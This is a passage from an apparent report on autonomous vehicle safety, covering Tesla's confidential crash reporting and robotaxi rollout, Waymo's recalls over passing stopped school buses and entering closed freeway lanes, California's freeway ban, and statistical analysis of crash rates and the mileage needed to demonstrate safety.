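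NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had blamed a drunk driver, according to a news story that NHTSA cited. The agency asked more generally what Tesla does when a lawsuit or complaint alleges something that the company's own data does not support. If Tesla waits for its data to confirm an allegation, it will fail to report crashes that the data does not capture.

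Tesla sent its first answers on November 21 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential forever. Tesla's lawyer argued in the company's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that competitors could learn from how Tesla finds and investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to "smear Tesla's brand". No outcome of the audit was known by early December 2026, so outsiders have only Tesla's own statement that it fixed the problem.

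### What Tesla keeps confidential

Tesla withholds the narrative, software version and operating domain from readers of its crash reports, as NHTSA allows. Readers can learn that a Tesla crashed with a driver assistance system on, but not what the car did.

On August 22, 2026, a Model Y crossed the grass median of Route 55 in New Jersey, hit a tree and then struck an SUV in the oncoming lanes, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*, matched local news of the crash to a redacted report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. That report lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

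The software may not have caused the crash. The reporting rules also cover crashes in which the driver took over during the 30 seconds before impact. The narrative might show whether that happened here, but the public can't read it.

Tesla reported a record 236 driver assistance crashes for July 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of the four with Autopilot or FSD. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further deaths. A higher count may just reflect more driving with the systems on, but people can't judge a company's response to a fatal crash if they don't know its software was involved.

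Tesla has asked for the same secrecy in the defect investigations. In December 2025, it requested confidential treatment for data on 22 crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025), and in March 2026 it sent a second letter requesting the same for data on eight more. In the visibility case, it claimed confidentiality for its entire 2025 response to follow-up questions, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

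Some of this material probably contains trade secrets, but a short account of a crash usually doesn't. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the readable narrative from a September 2026 report on a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas. The car was driving past a work zone with two riders when it went over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later claimed to have sought medical care. These details seem unlikely to help a competitor.

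### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

In 2021, California's DMV began examining how Tesla described its systems. In November 2023, it brought formal accusations against the company's licenses to make and sell cars. It argued that Tesla's advertisements implied the cars could drive themselves, when they "could not at the time of those advertisements, and cannot now", according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

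In 2025 an administrative judge found that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had broken California law. The California DMV adopted the decision on December 16 and announced it in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to correct the problem before imposing a penalty.

Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on February 17, 2026, the California DMV said it would not suspend Tesla's licenses (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The suspension would have lasted 30 days, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026).

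The threat of losing sales for a month in California got Tesla to remove one word from its advertisements, which criticism from NHTSA had not done. But the department had needed more than four years to get that result, and it did not ask for any change to the software. Tesla could also give the same impression in other ways. That July, NHTSA sent the company a list of doubtful statements that included a slogan on Tesla's website, "Drives for You", with a footnote explaining that the driver must supervise.

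### Robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's usual defense, that the owner should have been watching the road, does not work for a taxi. In June 2025, the company launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). Within days, NHTSA was looking into reports that the cars had broken traffic laws.

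A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Tesla how the robotaxis would handle poor weather, among other things. The agency's visibility investigation was already open, and the new cars would also rely on cameras. InsideEVs reported that Tesla answered but claimed that every answer was confidential business information. People in Austin therefore shared the road with the cars without knowing what Tesla had told the regulator about rain or fog.

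Tesla began cautiously, with a dozen cars in one city, an observer in each car and only selected passengers. In August 2025 Musk announced that anyone could pay for a ride starting in September, and Tesla began a limited service in San Francisco, with drivers at the wheel to comply with California's rules, according to heise online. By October 2026, 16 months after the launch, NHTSA put the robotaxi fleet at roughly 1,000 cars. The agency had not finished either of its FSD investigations.

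### The Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. An observer in a Cybercab in service therefore cannot reach for the wheel, as one in a Model Y can. Tesla told NHTSA that it planned to add cars and locations gradually.

Some federal safety standards assume that a car has a driver and controls. Zoox had obtained an exemption for its robotaxis that summer, with conditions. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every standard that applied to it. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla didn't need NHTSA's approval first.

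The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind that certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency is considering how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. Tesla may be right, since a rule about mirrors makes little sense for a car that nobody drives. But a company that can decide for itself which standards apply can also avoid the conditions that come with an exemption. The audit covers the vehicle's equipment and Tesla's paperwork, so it won't show how well the software drives.

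Cybercabs were involved in eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report. Companies have to report even trivial collisions involving an automated driving system, and other drivers may have been at fault in some of the eight. It is a good sign early in a rollout that the riskier driving is still done with test drivers, but two months with a few cars is too little to judge the software.

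Remote staff also help the robotaxis. In a critic's blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports and questioned whether Tesla's cars really operate at Level 4. That depends on what the operators did. A Level 4 car may receive advice from a person, but if it needs someone to drive it out of trouble, Tesla still relies on a safety driver, who now works remotely.

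On September 23 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review of the petition on October 9, covering both the Model Y and the Cybercab, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The federal crash order did not require Tesla to report the incidents because there were no crashes. The February 2023 recall of FSD had listed its response to changes in the speed limit as one of the faults.

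## Waymo's recalls, school buses and freeway ban, 2024 to 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a much larger robotaxi service than Tesla. In November 2026 it had 4,488 cars that could drive with nobody on board, while Tesla had roughly 1,000 robotaxis. Waymo also has a better claim to being careful. It enters new cities in steps, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and its Safety Board decides on recalls. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

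Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway work zones, and in both cases they did so again after Waymo had updated the software. This happened even though Waymo had safety committees, monitoring and years of experience. Uber had no operational safety department before the Tempe crash, so we can't tell from its failures how well such a department would have worked.

Waymo's first three recalls followed collisions with objects. In February 2024 it recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart. The truck was being towed at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move. That June it recalled 672 cars after an empty one hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars over a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had updated the cars before it filed each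 recall.

### How a rule about buses went wrong

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side, is out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for school buses and then drive past them while the lights were still flashing.

The fault came from a rule with a sensible purpose. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This had not caused the problem before, but a software release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo described the result in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

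1. A car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software decided that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car moved off to get out of the way, and passed the bus.

The cars had detected the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it, but their software prioritized "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over waiting for the bus. Waymo's remedy removed that priority. That makes this a clear case of misaligned behavior. It was also a regression introduced by a software update.

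A bad prediction also contributed. A bus doesn't move while it is loading children, so a car waiting beside it is rarely in its way. But if the software had ranked its priorities correctly, the car would have kept waiting even with the wrong prediction.

The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023 had a similar fault. It prioritized clearing the lane over staying still.

Waymo said no collisions resulted and its cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. Such detection lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a bus can hide a child from the sensors until she steps out from in front of it. This is a good reason to require drivers to stop even when they can't see anyone.

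Waymo did not explain why its testing had missed the fault. The August change applied to prediction in general, so engineers may have had no particular reason to test how it handled school buses.

### Seventy-one days to a recall

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes its stop arm | 0 |
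| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | 25 |
| October 30 | The Field Safety Committee decides to send out an urgent fix | 38 |
| November 5 | The first cars get the fix | 44 |
| November 17 | All the cars have it | 56 |
| December 2 | The Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars | 79 |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the September 22 incident, which led to no police citation, but the company realized only later that it was the first of a series. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the number of Waymo cars passing school buses found the cause. Waymo was therefore tracking how often its cars made this mistake, whereas Tesla apparently had no ready count of how often Full Self-Driving ran red lights.

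In September the Atlanta station WXIA-TV showed video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened its case because of a media report. Waymo hasn't said exactly when its engineers discovered the problem, so it's unclear whether they did so before the agency got involved.

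When NHTSA opened the case, it said Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars covered about 16 million miles between the first known event and the last installation of the fix, although some cars had the fix for the final 12 days. Waymo knew of 12 citations over this period. It did not report taking any cars off the road or keeping them away from school buses while it worked on the problem.

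Some of the delay had a good reason. Waymo tested the fix and then installed it on a few cars at a time, which reduces the chance of sending a new fault to the whole fleet. But a gradual rollout also leaves the old fault in the other cars for longer. The last of the 12 citations came on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix.

Before deciding on a recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The comparison is relevant because someone who can't get a Waymo may ride with a human driver who does the same. But Waymo can correct thousands of cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers, so a fault is worth fixing quickly even if human drivers do no better. The Field Safety Committee seems to have understood this, because it ordered the fix without waiting for the comparison.

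Waymo called the recall voluntary. NHTSA had not publicly demanded one, but its investigation had been open for more than six weeks. The agency sent Waymo a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the day after the Safety Board's decision. Unlike Tesla in 2023, Waymo did not dispute that its software had a defect. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

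### What Austin asked for

In November 2025 the senior counsel of the Austin Independent School District in Texas wrote to Waymo about 19 cases the district had counted in which the company's cars illegally passed its school buses. In one of them, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo, and it drove on "while the student was still in the road".

At least five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had said it was updating the software, according to Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo was still installing the fix for part of November, so some of the cars may not have had it, and the five incidents don't show that it failed.

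The district asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off times. On November 24, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told Reuters that Waymo refused to halt operations around schools. It also reported another incident on December 1, involving a bus that was loading children, two weeks after every car was supposed to have the fix.

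Waymo said the updates finished by November 17 had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It couldn't yet be sure the fix had worked. If it had, a halt would have kept safe cars off the road, but the district was asking only for a pause of a few hours on school days in one city. Zoox had stopped its whole driverless service earlier that year after a collision that hurt nobody, though it wasn't yet charging fares.

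By January 2026 the district knew of 20 incidents in that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Two more followed on January 12 and January 14, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating the January 12 incident and the others in Austin, and intends to recommend ways to prevent more. There was only one further incident by early January, after 19 in the autumn, which suggests that the fix helped, but the winter holidays kept buses off the road for part of that time. The two later incidents show that the problem persisted.

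### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation after almost 13 months, well beyond its target, and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. NHTSA had opened the same kind of investigation into Tesla's Autopilot remedy in 2024.

NHTSA said it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that most occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software fix. The agency has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

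Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the rate per mile could still have fallen a long way. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and NHTSA's investigation then ran for almost another year while the fleet was growing. To show whether the rate fell, NHTSA would need to publish the number of incidents and the miles driven in each period.

Even so, Waymo had presented the update as a remedy for the defect, and its cars kept passing school buses afterward. The August 2025 prediction change may not explain these later cases. The update could have corrected the ranking only in some situations, in which case the later cases would be misaligned behavior. They would not be misaligned behavior if the cars had simply failed to see that a bus's lights were flashing, which is also possible.

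Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but a weak measure, because police can cite only the violations that someone sees or records. The first event that Waymo traced to this fault led to no citation, and schools were also closed for much of the summer.

### A flooded road and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo responded much faster when one of its cars drove into floodwater. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

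This shrank the operating domain but did not correct how the cars behaved in a flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told it to amend the filing once it could describe one. A smaller domain works as a temporary measure even before anyone understands the fault. Austin's schools had requested a similar restriction five months earlier, but Waymo would not keep its cars away from certain places at certain hours.

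Waymo also quickly reported its most serious incident near a school. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The company told NHTSA the same day and sent the required crash report five days later. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Cruise, by contrast, had sent NHTSA two written reports that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

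### Work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo tested on California's freeways for years before offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later it was offering them in five markets: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waiting was sensible, because a mistake at 65 mph is much more dangerous than one at 25. Freeways also have hazards that are rare on city streets, such as long closures with people working a few feet from fast traffic.

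On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway work zone. Five more did the same on April 19. The closures were planned, so Waymo could have known about them without relying on its cars to detect the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned about closures and responded to them.

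A month later, on May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for ongoing construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognized the work zone.

One passenger said their robotaxi had "blasted through cones" and sped up, with police in the distance. Waymo offered three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

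The "and/or" makes it unclear how much of the fault lay in perception. In Phoenix, by Waymo's account, the cars did not recognize the closures. In the Bay Area, at least some cars apparently recognized the work zone, or had enough information to, but treated it as less important than other hazards, which Waymo did not name. A car might, for example, leave its lane to avoid a slow truck and treat the gap between two cones as open road.

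The school-bus fault was similar. In both cases, Waymo's cars pursued a good goal, either not blocking a bus or avoiding hazards on a freeway, at the expense of something more important. Better sensors would not have fixed either fault, because the software also had to prioritize the right goal. Waymo deserves some credit for saying this, since it would have been easier to report that the cars had failed to see the cones. Tesla left the cause blank when it recalled Full Self-Driving over its behavior at intersections in 2023.

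### The June return

On May 19, the day after the seven incidents, Waymo stopped running its driverless cars on freeways. Nobody had been hurt, and no regulator had ordered the company to stop. Waymo said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators", according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars.

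In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA dates to June 17, Waymo promised better software but gave few details. An amended version in July described three main changes: the cars would recognize freeway work zones more reliably, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow down if they seemed to be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a work zone.

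Slowing down was probably the most useful of the three, because it didn't depend on the other two working perfectly. A car that wrongly entered a work zone would still be moving more slowly when it reached the people there.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25, after 37 days away. This looks like incremental deployment working as intended, because Waymo found a dangerous behavior before it caused a crash, withdrew from the roads where it occurred, identified causes and changed the software. Most companies that kept driving after a dangerous incident, including Cruise, did much less.

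### Eleven more incidents

The incidents started again in the fall. Waymo's cars had eight involving closed freeway lanes from October 1 to November 6 and three more on November 9, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo had reported 13 between April 11 and May 18, a period about as long as the one from October 1 to November 6. The June software did not prevent these incidents, and it's impossible to tell whether it made them less likely without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

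On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Video of an officer swerving in front of the car spread widely.

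Hogan admitted in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* to being confused by a first encounter with a traffic break, but had slowed down and stayed behind the police. No sign or lane marking tells a driver to do this, so the driver has to infer what the officer wants. Hogan argued that this social side of driving was always going to be the hardest part for robotaxis. Waymo's software may well have detected the police car accurately but treated it as another slow vehicle to overtake.

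Waymo apparently kept its driverless cars on California's freeways through October. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports only two freeway halts there in 2026, one in May and one in November. From what Waymo has published, it is hard to explain why freeway driving stopped in May but continued through October. Eight incidents spread over five weeks can each look like a separate oddity, and are less obviously an emergency than seven in one day. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". But it had told NHTSA in July that it had fixed this kind of behavior, so even one or two new cases were a reason to doubt the fix.

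### California's freeway ban

On November 11, two days after the last three incidents and before Waymo had acted, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars had done this after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The order became public on November 17.

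The DMV had gained the power to impose this kind of limit only in April 2026. It barred the service from the roads where the danger was and let it keep running elsewhere. A regulator can impose a narrow penalty earlier and on weaker evidence, because a mistake does the company less harm.

To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV gave no date for a return, whereas in June Waymo had decided for itself when it was ready.

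The ban applied only in California, but on November 17 Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. This was the right decision, since a car in Phoenix runs much the same software as one in San Francisco, but Waymo made it only after California, its largest state, had forced it off the freeways there. Waymo kept operating on surface streets and testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. It stressed that the incidents the DMV had cited involved no collisions or injuries.

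That is true, and it helps in judging how much harm the cars have done, but it's less useful for judging the fault. A car that drives through a work zone at speed can avoid a collision because it reacts to the people there or because nobody is in its path, and Waymo has not published enough to show which it was. None of these incidents required a federal crash report, because the cars hit nothing.

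### The two November recalls

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, which appears to be its entire driverless fleet. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Waymo said this could happen in "unusual circumstances" and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For the time being, it kept its cars off the affected roads, as it had with the floods.

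Waymo filed a new recall for the closed-lane problem, treating it as a separate defect, while the DMV considered it a repeat of the May incidents. The two faults may differ technically, because lanes can be closed for reasons other than construction, and the new recall also covers newer cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system. But both pose the same danger to a worker in a closed lane, and counting them separately makes the June remedy look more successful than it was.

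The other recall concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision, so Waymo's statement that nobody had crashed applies only to the freeway incidents. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently moved once it could no longer see the officer.

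Several companies' software has acted as though something it had stopped detecting no longer mattered. Uber's discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, and Zoox's could lose track of a person lying beside the car. A human driver who lost sight of an officer behind a passing truck would normally assume that the officer was still there.

Waymo finished correcting this fault on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The results of the correction were still unknown in early December.

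### Growth in the meantime

Waymo kept expanding throughout this period. The school-bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488, 46% more. In August 2026 the CPUC allowed Waymo to serve more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that Waymo had cars in 15 US cities by then, and that they kept meeting situations they were not prepared for.

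In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes during the same weeks. Waymo could reasonably respond to that fault by restricting only freeways, since a larger service area doesn't have to include them. The school-bus fault, which NHTSA was still investigating, would be harder to avoid this way because nearly every new neighborhood has school buses.

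Expansion also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. If Waymo halves the rate of a mistake but doubles its driving, the number of incidents stays the same. The improvement would be easy to see if the fleet held steady after the fix. Waymo can calculate the rate from its mileage data, which the school district in Austin and the road crews on Route 101 do not have.

Waymo's cars kept making the same mistakes around stopped school buses and closed lanes after the company had identified what was wrong and sent out new software. That doesn't fit Hogan's expectation that the cars will learn the unwritten rules of driving "recall by recall", much as people learn them from experience. The expectation may still hold for situations the cars have never encountered.

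On December 2, Waymo opened its service in six more cities, including Dallas, Houston and Miami, to riders aged 13 to 17 who link their accounts to a parent's, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. As of November 30, Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed-lane recall. As of December 5, it was not known to have returned to the freeways.

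## What crash rates and miles driven can show

Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes while the company was reporting 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous fault, because the rate is an average over all its driving and the fault may appear only once in millions of miles. Simple arithmetic shows how far a fleet must drive to find such a fault or rule one out.

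### How many miles prove a low failure rate

Suppose a fleet fails r times per mile on average, and a failure on one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

To show with 95% confidence, the usual standard, that its cars fail less than r times per mile, a company has to drive about 3/r miles without a failure. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of driving n miles without a failure would be e^(−rn). That chance has to be no more than 5%, and setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996. For example, a company has to drive about 3 million miles without a failure to show that its cars fail less than once in a million miles.

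*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

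Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Waymo has since driven about the 275 million miles their calculation requires, but it did so by running a taxi service. Waymo says it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, and at more than 4 million miles a week it would have passed 275 million in July. That distance alone doesn't prove that Waymo matches the human death rate, because the calculation also requires that nobody died and that the failure rate stayed the same.

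### The chance of seeing a fault

By the same arithmetic, if a dangerous behavior occurs on average once every N miles, a fleet that drives M miles has a 1 − e^(−M/N) chance of producing it at least once.

In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. If a fault occurs once every 5 million miles, M/N is 0.4 after one week, and the chance of at least one occurrence is 33%. Rarer faults take much longer to appear:

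| The fault occurs once every | Chance in the first week at 2 million miles a week | Time to a 95% chance at 2 million miles a week | Time to a 95% chance at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 86% | 10 days | 5 days |
| 5 million miles | 33% | 7 to 8 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 50 million miles | 4% | 17 months | 9 months |
| 500 million miles | 0.4% | 14 years | 7 years |

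These are the chances that the behavior happens, and the chance that anyone recognizes it as a fault may be lower. If the company notices only one occurrence in ten, it has a 4% chance of noticing the behavior in the first week, compared with the 33% chance that the behavior happens.

The formula also treats all miles alike. A company can drive millions of miles during the summer holidays and learn almost nothing about how its cars behave around school buses. Faults appear sooner in a larger fleet, but only because more people encounter them. At 2 million miles a week, a fault that occurs once every 5 million miles will occur about 21 times a year, and doubling the fleet doubles that number.

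### How updates weaken the evidence

Both calculations assume that the cars keep behaving the same way, but a software update can change that. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles without the school-bus fault, but that record could not show that the next release would introduce it.

A very cautious company might count only the miles driven since its latest software update. If it updated monthly and its fleet drove 4 million miles a week, it would collect about 17 million miles on each version. Even if it saw no failures in those miles, it could rule out only faults that occur more often than about once in 6 million miles, and it would learn almost nothing about the rate of deaths.

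Disregarding all mileage from before a software update would be too strict, since an update that helps a car recognize gates probably won't change how it treats cyclists. But mileage can't show which behaviors an update left unchanged. Engineers have to determine that by examining the change and testing the new version, and Waymo's testing did not catch the school-bus fault.

Waymo's published crash rates combine all its software releases. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions, and that recent miles carry more weight in the combined rate because the fleet has grown. The second point is fair. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it drove more than a third of its total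 in the first half of 2026.

Waymo also points out that researchers pool data on different manufacturers' automatic brakes to measure how well the technology prevents crashes. That is a sensible method, but it won't show whether one manufacturer's latest brakes are faulty. Similarly, Waymo's pooled rate describes its service so far and doesn't measure the safety of its latest software. To assess new software, Waymo relies on testing each release against the company's own safety criteria.

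### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts every crash in which one of its driverless cars hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, so comparing a taxi fleet with a citywide average would unfairly make the fleet look more dangerous.

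Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers. Waymo adjusts for this with a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury crash rate by almost half. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or air bag deployments, so human drivers may look safer on those measures than they are.

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 183 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 1,024. An air bag went off in 80 Waymo crashes, compared with about 437 expected for human drivers. Three Waymo crashes caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected.

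That last reduction is uncertain because it is based on a count of only three. The standard calculation for rare events gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case "unknown" until it gets one.

For injury crashes, Waymo publishes counts by type. The intervals below come from applying the same calculation to those counts:

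| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
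| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, where careful driving makes more difference, and smallest in rear-end crashes, where its cars often can't do much about the driver behind. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), also found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo still uses the paper's methods.

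### An independent check

Waymo collects the data, designs the comparison and benefits from a good result, so outside studies are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same metropolitan areas.

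They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, instead of estimating how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have called the police. They decided that a person would have, or might have, in only 159 of the crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference.

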